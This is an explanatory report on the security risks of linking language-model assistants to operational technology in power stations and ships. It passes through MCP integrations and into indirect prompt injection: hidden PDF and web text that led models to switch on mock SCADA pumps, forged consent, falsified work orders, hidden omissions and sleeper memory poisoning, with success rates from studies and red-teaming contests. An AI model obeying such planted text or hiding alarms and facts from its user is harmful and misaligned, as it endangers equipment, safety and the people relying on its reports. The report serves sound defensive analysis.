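# Security risks of connecting language-model assistants to operational technology in energy and shipping

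## Operational technology and how language-model assistants are connected to it

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as turbines, circuit breakers, pumps and ship engines. In its 2023 guide to OT security, NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term broadly to include any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, from industrial control to transport and building automation. Office computers handle information, whereas an error in OT can have direct physical effects, such as a boiler running dry because of a wrong number in a pump controller.

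Power companies, plant operators and shipping companies are now connecting language-model assistants to data from their operational technology. An assistant is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) connected to an organisation's data or tools. It answers questions in ordinary language, and some assistants also take actions. Assistants are appealing because plants and ships record far more than anyone has time to read, and getting at the records usually takes special software and someone who knows how to use it. But through the connection, an attacker or a simple error can change what the assistant tells people and does, and sensitive data can leave the company by a new route. The potential harm depends largely on which systems the assistant reads, by what path, and where its output goes.

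### From the sensor to the office

In the cooling-water system of a gas-fired power station, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer in a cabinet nearby, reads the sensor many times a second and starts a standby pump when the pressure falls below a set value. It does this without waiting for a person or the company network. The layer above the controller is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that control-room operators use to monitor and command the equipment remotely. A historian, a database for time-stamped measurements, keeps the readings. The British software company AVEVA advertises its widely used historian, *PI System*, as storing decades of data at sub-second resolution and passing them on to analytics tools, outside partners or the cloud. The last layer is the ordinary company network, where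 engineers, maintenance planners and power traders work with the historian's data or a copy of it.

A merchant ship has much the same layers in a smaller space. Engine controllers regulate fuel and cooling, and a power management system starts and stops generators as the electrical load changes. On the bridge, the navigation systems combine a satellite positioning receiver, radar, electronic charts and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships report their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Other ships and shore stations receive these messages, and commercial services gather them into worldwide feeds. A satellite link connects the ship to its shore office, where staff follow fuel consumption, order spare parts and plan voyages. Some vessels can also be controlled over the link to shore. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues,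 2025) describes land-based remote operation centres in which an operator watches a vessel continuously and intervenes when its automation fails. Most centres still assign one operator to each vessel, though the industry expects one person or a small team to supervise many.

Engineers sort these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 (the equipment) to 5 (the business network). The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies. The ship column fits only roughly because the model was developed for factories.

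| Level | What sits there | Power station | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Pressure sensor, pump motor | Engine temperature sensor, rudder drive |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC that starts the standby pump | Engine and generator controllers |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA screens in the control room | Displays in the engine control room and on the bridge |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Data server on board |
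| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Maintenance planning, power trading | Shore office, beyond the satellite link |

According to CISA, companies typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3, for instance a small pre-trained model that runs on a controller and flags odd vibration. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, "potentially on data exported from the OT network". This is common practice, but nothing in the technology enforces it. A model's requests can also reach levels far below the one where it runs. An assistant on an office laptop runs at level 4, but if the company gives it a tool that queries the SCADA server, its requests reach level 2.

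### What an assistant consists of

The language model at the centre of an assistant is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation of it, piece by piece. It cannot observe the plant directly. Apart from patterns acquired in training, it can use only its context, which is the text that the surrounding software supplies for each answer: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's question, and anything else the software adds. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, as CISA notes, so the same question about the same data may produce different replies. Control engineers, by contrast, expect a controller to respond identically to identical inputs.

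The surrounding software can add to the context by retrieval: it searches a store of manuals, drawings or maintenance records for passages that match the question and copies them in. The model can also prompt an addition through a tool call. It writes a structured request, and the software recognises the request, carries it out and copies the result into the context. The model only writes text, so the software determines whether the request has any effect. *AISStream-MCP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a question-answering system for port staff. When a user asks whether a vessel named Alpha has left its route, the model writes a line that names the tool "ais.stream" and the ship "Alpha". A server executes the line and returns the ship's latest position, which the model then compares with the planned route.

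Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of assistant and data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, replaces these with a common format. An MCP server sits in front of a data source and publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. Any assistant that supports the standard can call them. In *Introducing SignalK MCP Server*, Bentley describes his MCP server for Signal K, an open data format and server software for boats. Its five tools provide a system overview, the vessel's navigation state, nearby ships on AIS, active alarms and a list of the data streams on board. None of these tools changes anything aboard, but MCP also allows tools that do, such as one that switches off a pump.

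### One question, step by step

Suppose an engineer at the power station types "Which pumps are running?" into an assistant that has read access to the historian, so it can retrieve values but not change them.

The chat program sends the model a text containing the company's instructions (answer briefly, use metric units), descriptions of the available tools and, at the end, the four-word question. The model first outputs a tool call, a request for the current status of every signal with "pump" in its name. The chat program forwards the request to the MCP server, which logs in to the historian with its own credentials and runs an ordinary database query. The query returns three rows, each with a time, showing pump 1 running, pump 2 stopped and pump 3 running. The server turns the rows into text, and the chat program appends that text to everything it sent before and sends it all to the model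 again. The model then writes that pumps 1 and 3 are running.

The model reworded three rows without inspecting any of the pumps. If the signal from pump 3 froze an hour ago, the answer is an hour out of date, even if it sounds confident.

The second text held the company's instructions, the engineer's question and the historian's rows in one continuous sequence. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give some parts more weight, but the marks are themselves part of the text and the learned weighting can fail. A language model lacks the separation between commands and stored values that prevents a value from becoming a command in a well-built database program. For example, the description field for pump 2 might contain a note that an engineer once wrote for colleagues, "check with the shift lead before quoting this status". Because the note is worded as an instruction, the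 model's reply may well advise checking with the shift lead.

Here that is harmless, and even useful. In *AI Powered OT DevOps*, a product manager's talk to AVEVA customers, Hawkes (2026) concludes more generally that models "will happily follow any instructions that make it to the model". He overstates this a little, since models ignore many such instructions, but he is right that nobody can reliably guarantee which ones they will ignore. Deliberately planting such an instruction in text that a model will read is called indirect prompt injection.

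Operators rely on the same property when they set an assistant up. Bentley advises boat owners to write a context document that explains what each signal means and which values are normal. Without it, the assistant answers a question about the battery with only the raw readings, which are 13.2 volts, 85 per cent charge, and a current of minus 15.3 amps on a path that ends in the number 288. With it, the assistant replies that the main house battery is healthy and that the draw is typical of the fridge and electronics overnight. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, and the assessment depends on the document, so whoever writes or edits the document can influence that assessment.

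### Five degrees of connection

Companies connect assistants in very different ways, and it helps to rank the connections by how close they bring the model to the equipment.

1. Files exported by hand. An engineer saves a month of pump readings as a spreadsheet and uploads it to the assistant. No standing link exists, and the data grow stale from the moment of export.
2. Queries on a copy. The control network pushes its data out to a second database on the company network, and the assistant queries that one. If the transfer runs strictly one way, no request from the assistant can travel back in.
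3. Live read access. The assistant's tool calls reach a system that the plant or ship is actually using, such as the production historian or the SCADA server. It can retrieve values but not alter them.
4. Recommendations that feed into work orders or voyage plans. The assistant's output goes into a maintenance schedule, a production plan or a proposed route, on which people or other software then act.
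5. Write access. A tool call changes a value or sends a command: it alters a set-point, opens a breaker, edits a controller's configuration.

The first three degrees describe how data reach the assistant and the last two describe where its output goes, so one assistant can easily combine them. For example, an assistant that reads only a copy of the data may still write work orders. In such a case, the higher degree is the one to use, because it shows how far a wrong output can travel without anyone retyping it.

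Letting an assistant read live data instead of a copy can cause practical problems even without an attacker. In an example invented by Hawkes, an engineer asks an assistant to analyse "Boiler 2" over the last month. The model searches for tags (a tag is the historian's name for one recorded signal), finds 200 boilers and requests a month of history for all of them, but the request times out. It then tries them one by one, and afterwards starts over with the boilers' events. Hawkes marks the accompanying load curve as an illustration, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Such requests could slow down a production historian that other people and programs also depend on, whereas an assistant working on a copy can at worst slow down the copy.

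An assistant's connection to a plant's data archive is read-only if someone has chosen tools and account permissions that make it so, and those settings can be changed. MathWorks' *AVEVA PI Server Access*, the documentation for an engineering toolbox, lists both read and write operations on the tags of a PI archive. Writing to an archive does not operate a pump, but it does change the record that engineers, reports and other software use as the plant's history.

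### What companies have connected so far

The documented integrations run from shipped software to conference slides, and vendors' language tends to blur the difference.

The Signal K server is in use, though on a small scale and on leisure craft. Bentley reports on a 1977 cruising sailboat whose owner connected it to the Claude desktop program, along with a second MCP server for a database of past readings. Over four months the owner held 89 conversations, which produced 252 calls for live data and 192 for historical data. The owner typically asked about the batteries in the morning or about the nearest vessel. The assurance of read-only access covers only the Signal K server, and what the second server can do depends on the access token the owner gives it. Because Claude runs in its maker's data centres, readings leave the boat with every question, even though nothing can come back to alter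 its equipment. One sailboat is weak evidence about shipping, but it does show how little effort such a connection takes, since Bentley puts the installation at about ten minutes.

In July 2025, HighByte, a US software company, released a data-integration product for industry in general, with a built-in MCP server. It offers a customer's data pipelines to assistants as tools, so the degree of connection depends on the pipelines the customer has built. PTC, which sells the industrial platform ThingWorx, has an MCP feature in public preview. PTC's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the feature as a way for AI agents (assistants that carry out several steps on their own) to reach industrial data and "perform actions across systems". That wording could include write access, at least to business software such as production scheduling.

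Emerson (2026) announced an assistant for two engineering products, one that simulates chemical processes and one that plans what a refinery will buy and make. Planners can use the assistant to draw up plans, assess a disruption and prepare crude-oil purchases. None of these uses involves plant control, but the assistant still belongs with the recommendations because the refinery eventually follows the plan.

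AVEVA's own MCP products would matter more than any of these, because so many plants keep their records in its historians, but they were still plans in May 2026. AVEVA (2026) listed them under "Looking ahead" in a press release of 20 May. In slides from the company's conference that month, *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure* (Afshari, 2026) describes an MCP server with access to "all PI System data, context, events" and a second server that connects a language model of the customer's choice. Hawkes's diagram extends further down the Purdue levels, with MCP gateways in front of the PI System, the SCADA products and the software behind operators' screens. He labels a more detailed drawing of the historian's tools "Future MCP Ideation". His list of uses includes answering questions about plant data, which is live read access, and generating or updating SCADA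 screens and point configurations (the settings that tell SCADA what each signal is), which is write access if done on a running system. Hawkes mentions sandboxes, separate test systems, for some of the administrative work. AVEVA (2026) also scheduled a session for 2 September on feeding data from its Historian product to language models through MCP, and the announcement mentions "automated decision support", but a scheduled session does not show that a product has been released.

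According to AVEVA's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries*, a conference abstract, the turbine maker, an AVEVA customer, built its own MCP server for the PI System without waiting for AVEVA. The server lets assistants query time-series data and recorded events, for predictive maintenance, from the gas turbines the company monitors around the world. This is the clearest case in the power sector of a company connecting operational data to language models on its own. The assistants have at least read access. It is unclear from the abstract whether the queries go to a live system or a copy, and whether engineers use the server every day or have only tried it out.

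Two other industrial projects go beyond read-only access. According to Decideo's *AVEVA Day France 2026* (2026), Axens, a French supplier of process technology, is combining real-time plant data with an agentic "copilot" that supports diagnosis and decisions. The project aims to cut the time to resolve an incident by 30 to 50 per cent and unplanned shutdowns by 10 to 20 per cent, but nobody has yet reported results against these targets. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing agents to run on computers close to the plant. According to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, these agents are designed to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", and initiating actions requires write access. The companies say personnel will stay in control of critical decisions, but this leaves open who decides which decisions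 are critical. The project builds on a monitoring system that has run for three years at a Chilean pulp and paper producer, but the agents are new.

The OPC Foundation (2026), which maintains OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, plans to convert more than 430 of its specifications into formats suited to retrieval and MCP. This would let assistants interpret signals from many makes of equipment and so make every connection listed above easier to build, although the conversion would not connect anything by itself.

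In the maritime sector, the better-documented systems are research prototypes. AISStream-MCP, the port system with the "ais.stream" tool, has live read access to a worldwide AIS feed, a memory of earlier questions and a database of static port information. Chen and colleagues tested it on 30 queries with GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, and measured accuracy, coherence, speed and user satisfaction. It answered 88 per cent of the queries correctly, and 85 per cent of those about anomalies, such as whether a ship had left its route. A comparison system with no live data or memory answered 75 per cent correctly overall. The researchers chose that system to make the contrast as clear as possible, so the gain mostly shows that live data help with live questions.

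Christensen and colleagues built Semantic Lookout, the prototype that comes closest to moving a ship. It covers the time between an alarm on an autonomous vessel and a remote operator taking over. Conventional software first computes a set of short paths that stay on open water and draws them, numbered, over the camera picture. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then picks one of the paths or tells the vessel to hold its position. The model is meant to recognise hazards by their meaning, such as a diver's flag or a boat on fire, where collision-avoidance software detects only shapes and distances. The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and once on the water with a test vessel. The model has limited write access. It can steer the vessel only for a short time and along a path that other software has already vetted, and an operator with a joystick can override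 it at once.

| Integration | Described by | Degree of connection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal K MCP server, leisure boats | Bentley | Live read access | In use |
| Intelligence Hub, industry generally | HighByte | Depends on the customer's pipelines | Released 2025 |
| AVA, process simulation and refinery planning | Emerson | Recommendations into plans | Product, new functions announced |
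| MCP server for gas-turbine data | AVEVA | Read access, live or on a copy | Built; routine use unclear |
| ThingWorx, industry generally | PTC | Read access, with actions possible | Public preview, December 2025 |
| MCP gateways for historian and SCADA | Hawkes | Live read access; configuration changes as an idea | Plan, May 2026 |
| Copilot at Axens | Decideo | Recommendations | Under way, targets only |
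| Agents from Schneider Electric and partners | Chemical Processing | Recommendations, possibly write access | In development |
| AISStream-MCP, ports | Chen and colleagues | Live read access | Research prototype |
| Semantic Lookout, autonomous vessels | Christensen and colleagues | Write access, limited to vetted manoeuvres | Research prototype |

Most of these accounts come from companies with something to sell, and none gives the number of plants or ships running an assistant, so they are poor evidence of how common such connections are. They are more useful for seeing where the technology is heading. The working systems mostly read data, and several of the announced ones would do more than that.

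### Manipulation and disclosure

Such a connection can cause two kinds of harm, manipulation and disclosure. Manipulation happens when someone alters what the assistant reads or how it responds, so that it gives wrong outputs or takes wrong actions. In the pump example, the assistant might report pump 2 as running when it has stopped or, if it has write access, stop pump 3. An honest error in the data or the model can have the same effect. Disclosure means that data reach people who have no right to them, as when the assistant gives a contractor the maintenance history of the whole station or sends it to an outside server. A spreadsheet uploaded by hand is enough for disclosure, but manipulation can affect equipment only if a person believes the assistant's output or a tool acts on it.

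In most office settings, people worry about disclosure first, and a company that suspects an intruder can take the server offline while it investigates. In operational technology, availability usually comes first. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, summarise NIST's guide as putting it at the top in most cases, ahead of confidentiality. A power station that shuts down to contain an intrusion causes the outage an attacker may have wanted, and a ship that loses its engine in a narrow channel cannot wait for a software update. Physical safety also ranks high because, as CISA notes, these systems run dams, water treatment and traffic, and can harm people or property.

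Secrecy often matters less for a single reading, since few people can do much with yesterday's pressure in one pipe. But an assistant with access to documents may well hold more sensitive data, such as the network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and safety information that CISA singles out as having enduring value to an adversary. An attacker who obtains these can use them to work out which pump to stop.

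## Manipulation through instructions hidden in documents and messages

An attacker who wants to stop a pump would normally have to break into the control network. But if the company has given an assistant a tool that stops pumps, the attacker may only need to put the instruction in a text that the assistant will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, as distinct from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instruction to the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes an indirect attack as involving three parties, namely a user with a legitimate task, an agent that works on it, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no right to direct the agent, and the user usually doesn't know that it is doing so.

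### From a planted sentence to an action

An attacker can manipulate an assistant without having access to it, by putting instructions in text that it will later read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and replies from other programs as possible carriers. Many people can introduce such text at a power station. Suppliers write data sheets, contractors fill in maintenance notes, and anyone who knows a planner's address can send an email.

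The planted text has no effect until an employee's question causes the software to retrieve it. Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of last month's work on pump 2, and the software adds the maintenance notes to the model's context. If a contractor has hidden an instruction in those notes for any AI system to stop pump 3, the model receives it in the same text as the company's instructions and the engineer's question.

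*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to this shared context, where hostile text can imitate trusted text despite the labels separating them. It also describes how an effective injection competes with the company's instructions for the model's attention and draws weight away from them. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it computes the next one.

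Developers cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want models to follow those instructions. An engineer who asks an assistant to work through a start-up checklist needs it to follow the steps. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well in existing tests by suppressing such context, but fail on tasks that depend on it.

The effect of an injected instruction depends on the assistant's tools. With read access alone, the assistant may give an engineer a false answer, such as that pump 3 is due for a shutdown. With write access it may stop the pump, and with a tool that sends messages it may leak data. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that none of this requires breaking an access control, because the assistant acts with permissions that the company gave it. An attacker can also plant the same instruction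 in many documents and wait. *AgentSys* (2026) lists this among the reasons why indirect injection can do more harm than direct injection.

### Entry points in plants, ships and ports

Power and shipping companies both handle a great deal of text from outsiders. The table lists the most likely ways for hidden instructions to reach an assistant and how much evidence there is that each one works.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Evidence |
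|---|---|---|
| Supplier data sheets and bids | Suppliers | Shown in a laboratory, on synthetic documents |
| Maintenance notes | Technicians, contractors | Shown in a laboratory, on synthetic documents |
| Cargo documents | Shippers, freight forwarders | Shown in a laboratory, on synthetic shipping manifests |
| Email attachments | Anyone with the address | Shown on a mock SCADA system |
| Web pages | Whoever runs or edits the page | Shown on a mock SCADA system |
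| Emails from ports and ships' agents | Ports, agents, impostors | Plausible, since email attacks work elsewhere |
| Alarm text and signal descriptions | Engineers, integrators, intruders | Plausible |
| Free-text fields in AIS messages | Anyone with a transmitter | Plausible |

Alarm text normally comes from the engineers who configure the system, so an attacker would need an insider, a compromised contractor or an earlier intrusion to plant instructions in it. The attack is still credible because an alarm list is much like a log file, and Wang and colleagues include log files among the places where researchers have hidden instructions for agents.

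AIS is easier to reach but leaves less room for text. A crew types in the ship's name and destination, at most 20 characters each, which is hardly enough for a useful instruction. AIS also carries safety messages of roughly 160 characters, which could hold one. Researchers already convert AIS data into text for language models. *AIS-LLM* (2025) turns ships' tracks into short natural-language prompts, and *Context-Enriched Natural Language Descriptions of Vessel Trajectories* (2026) turns them into narratives that can also mention ports, shipping lanes and weather. Both start from positions and movements, which are numerical and so cannot contain written instructions. The risk would come from a system that also passes destinations or safety messages to the model word for word. No one appears to have published an experiment testing this kind of injection.

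### Two demonstrations on mock control systems

The security blogger veganmosfet has twice got an assistant to switch on a simulated pump that its user never mentioned.

The blog post *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* describes a July 2025 test of Claude Sonnet 4, running in the Claude desktop program. The blogger connected the program to a simple imitation of WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product, through an open-source MCP server that gives assistants read and write access to WinCC. In the scenario, an engineer who uses the program for both SCADA work and everyday office tasks asks it to summarise a PDF that came by email. The visible page requests a pay review, but a hidden line, encoded and set in tiny white letters on a white background, tells the model to change the pump's value. Claude summarised the pay request correctly and also called the tool that writes to the pump.

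The attack depended on the engineer in the story having clicked "always accept" for this kind of request. The desktop program can ask the user to approve a tool call, but the engineer had grown tired of the prompts. A request to write to a pump would have looked odd in the middle of a pay-review summary, and an attentive engineer would probably have refused it. The demonstration shows that a permission granted for routine SCADA work also applied when the same program was reading the mail, but it does not show an attack getting past a working confirmation step.

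The blogger compares the case with the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which allows data theft. Here, a contaminated context and the ability to act were enough. Switching on a pump does not require sending anything out of the company, so controls on outgoing data would not have helped.

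In November 2025 the blogger tried the same idea on more models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. The agent was a home-made program that could fetch web pages, read files and use a mock SCADA system through MCP. The user asked it to fetch or summarise a web page that contained invisible text about a pump. The agent's standing instructions told it to prefer safe, read-only commands unless explicitly asked, and the description of the write tool warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. All six models switched the pump on anyway. They ranged from one with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to OpenAI's GPT-5.

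The same text worked on four open models. It combined a fake system error with a forged exchange in which the user had already agreed. The agent's log shows that, for the smallest model, the software puts each tool result in a turn labelled as the user's, and only an inner tag marks it as tool output. This helps explain why a forgery can work. The blogger had to write separate texts for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which presented the change as part of a puzzle. GPT-5 refused write operations without explicit permission, so its text also had to avoid sounding like a request.

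These experiments show that the attack is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it would succeed. The blogger shows one success per model and does not count the failures. He or she also tailored the text to the stronger models. The second agent did not need a user to approve its actions. A real plant would also have interlocks, which are safety circuits or logic that can prevent a pump from starting in the wrong state, whatever command the SCADA system sends.

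### Falsified work orders and shipping records

Most assistants in industry will work on documents long before anyone lets them control equipment such as pumps. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured prompt injection in six document tasks. The models had to turn product data sheets into standard digital records, classify chemical hazards from safety data sheets, write maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, extract data from suppliers' bids, write quality-control reports, and assign customs codes from shipping manifests.

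The researchers designed each attack to do one of five things: override the original instructions, leave out information, replace a true value with a false one, break the required format, or leak something confidential. They either hid the instruction in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1 per cent) succeeded. Success rates varied modestly by task, from an average of 59.0 per cent for customs to 70.4 per cent for product records and quality control.

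The kind of attack mattered more. Falsification worked best in every task and succeeded in 97 per cent of predictive maintenance trials. Instructions to leave something out succeeded in only 27 per cent of maintenance trials, against 78 per cent in quality control. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works so well because it resembles normal use. A command to ignore all previous instructions looks suspicious, whereas a remark that a value is wrong and needs correcting could appear in any legitimate maintenance note. The model has no second source to check the remark against. The planner then receives a well-formed work order with a wrong number in it, much as if someone had altered the measurement itself.

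| Model | Attack success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The headline figure is the mean of these five. Three of them are small open models that were old by the time of the study, and the two commercial models average about 33 per cent. An operator using a current commercial model should therefore expect a rate well below 65 per cent. But 45 per cent of the falsifications succeeded against Claude, which resisted nearly everything else, and all of them succeeded against GPT-4o. When one bid contained an instruction to change the price to one cent, Claude used the real price of 11,040 dollars and reported the attempt in its output. In another bid, it warned about a confidential reference number but included the number in the warning.

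The 65.1 per cent figure also combines two kinds of attack. Instructions hidden in the source document, the only kind that counts as indirect injection here, succeeded 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.2 per cent for instructions added to the prompt. The language models under test generated the documents from templates, and the researchers checked and edited them, so the texts may be tidier than a real technician's notes. The researchers counted successes by searching the outputs for telltale text. If the search did not distinguish obeying an instruction from quoting it in a warning, the figures for the more careful models are too high.

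The paper also contains inconsistencies. It lists the Claude model as both "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" and "Claude Sonnet 5", which are different models. It describes three variants of each attack, which would require 4,500 trials, while a total of 3,000 would fit two variants. These problems don't undermine the large gap between models or the strength of falsification, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

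### Success rates against stronger models

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a far larger test, unrelated to industry, as a public competition with a 40,000-dollar prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, roughly 3 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a partner in the study, stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model failed at least once.

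To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and planted text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. An attack that kept an alarm out of a shift report would work the same way. The scenarios come closest to physical equipment in home automation, where one entry tried to open a garage door.

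The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. Contractors who write maintenance notes would know far less about the company's assistant, unless they had helped install it.

Changing the model helps, but a more capable model is not necessarily safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and could easily be due to chance. An attacker can also develop a text on one model and have a fair chance of success against an assistant built on another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful texts on every model, and those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time. One template, which pretends that the conversation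 takes place in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models after minor changes.

Later rounds use new scenarios and newer models. Anthropic reports one round in the July 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5, covering 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had already worked across models. A single attempt succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates rose to 2.0 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, although outside organisations helped build the test.

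OpenAI's own tests reverse Anthropic's ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's report found Sol the most robust and Luna the weakest, with 43.9 per cent of attacks on Luna succeeding within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), give Luna the lowest average failure rate against indirect attacks, 2.94 per cent, and Sol the highest, 3.77 per cent. Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, so a model that resists malicious instructions from a user may still be much more vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document.

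The newest results come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results matter particularly for plants and ships, because an operator that wants to keep its data on site will be drawn to an open model on its own computers, and several open models are among the easiest to manipulate.

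The best models have clearly become better at resisting hidden instructions, but the security expert Schneier (2026) maintains in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that such attacks are impossible to prevent in general, even as developers get better at blocking specific ones. A reader objected under his post that the paper behind this claim concerns a different attack, and that future models might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable, but the assistants that companies are connecting today do not separate the two.

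### What happens when attackers try again

Even a low rate is a poor guarantee against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 per cent, it fails with probability 0.995. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them all fail with probability 0.995^100, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39,

or 39 per cent. After 139 attempts it passes one half, and after 1,000 it exceeds 99 per cent.

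Real attempts are not independent, and most measurements fall below the formula's predictions. The table compares the two, using Anthropic's figures and an older Gray Swan test of especially strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
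|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

An average attack success rate hides differences between targets. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, with 200 attack attempts on each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54 per cent. All the successes were in one task, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, about nine of the tasks should have had at least one success. The average is therefore a poor guide for an operator, whose own assistant may be nearly immune or may be far more vulnerable than the average suggests.

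Attackers can learn from repeated attempts. In the competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, and for some models they rose faster once participants had found a template they could reuse. Learning this way requires feedback, which a supplier who sends one data sheet a year will not get, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. But one planted text can count as many attempts. If it stays in a pump's maintenance records, the assistant reads it every time someone asks about that pump, and because developers build some randomness into the assistant's output, a text that fails at first may work later.

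The starting figure is uncertain. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5 per cent in the competition and 4.7 per cent in the older test, which used stronger attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites rates of 50 to 80 per cent against commercial coding agents. Nobody has published a comparable rate for a current model connected to a plant or a ship.

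### Instructions that persist in memory

Many assistants now keep a memory of facts and preferences from earlier conversations, which the software adds to later ones. An injection that reaches this memory can outlast the document that carried it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this attack sleeper memory poisoning and divide it into three steps. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must store a false memory while reading the attacker's document, the software must retrieve that memory in a later conversation, and the model must act on it.

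The researchers tested six models on news articles, legal filings, code and other ordinary documents, using attack texts that another language model had refined by trial and error. When a false memory was meant to influence later actions, such as how the assistant handles files, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5 per cent. For memories about preferences or conversational behaviour, the rates were 99.8 and 64.2 per cent respectively.

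To measure the later steps separately, the team placed poisoned memories among harmless ones and opened new conversations in a simulated agent environment. When the new task was related to the false memory, the software retrieved it at least 94 per cent of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. Both rates were much lower on unrelated tasks. Across all three steps, attacks aimed at the models' actions succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably accounts for the low end, since it rarely stored the memory.

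The team also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the memory in each product. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that the method also works on real products, but it does not measure how often a new attack would succeed.

No one has tested this on plant or ship records, but the steps would be the same. A maintenance planner might upload a supplier's bulletin in March that causes the assistant to store a false memory that the planner wants vibration warnings for pump 2 left out of weekly summaries. When the planner asked for a summary in June, the warnings would be missing. The bulletin would no longer be in the conversation, so a reviewer would see nothing unusual there and would have to look in the memory store for the cause.

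## Manipulation through false measurements, positions and records

An assistant that ignores every hidden instruction can still mislead its user if its data are false. If someone changes the historian's entry for pump 2 from "stopped" to "running", even a more capable model will repeat the error. A filter that looks for suspicious sentences won't catch the change, because the entry contains only a status and a time. Engineers call this false data injection, which means altering measurements so that software computes a wrong but plausible picture of the physical system.

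Grid operators were using software to estimate the condition of a network from imperfect measurements long before today's assistants existed. A known weakness in that software can let false data pass a test meant to catch errors.

### State estimation in power grids

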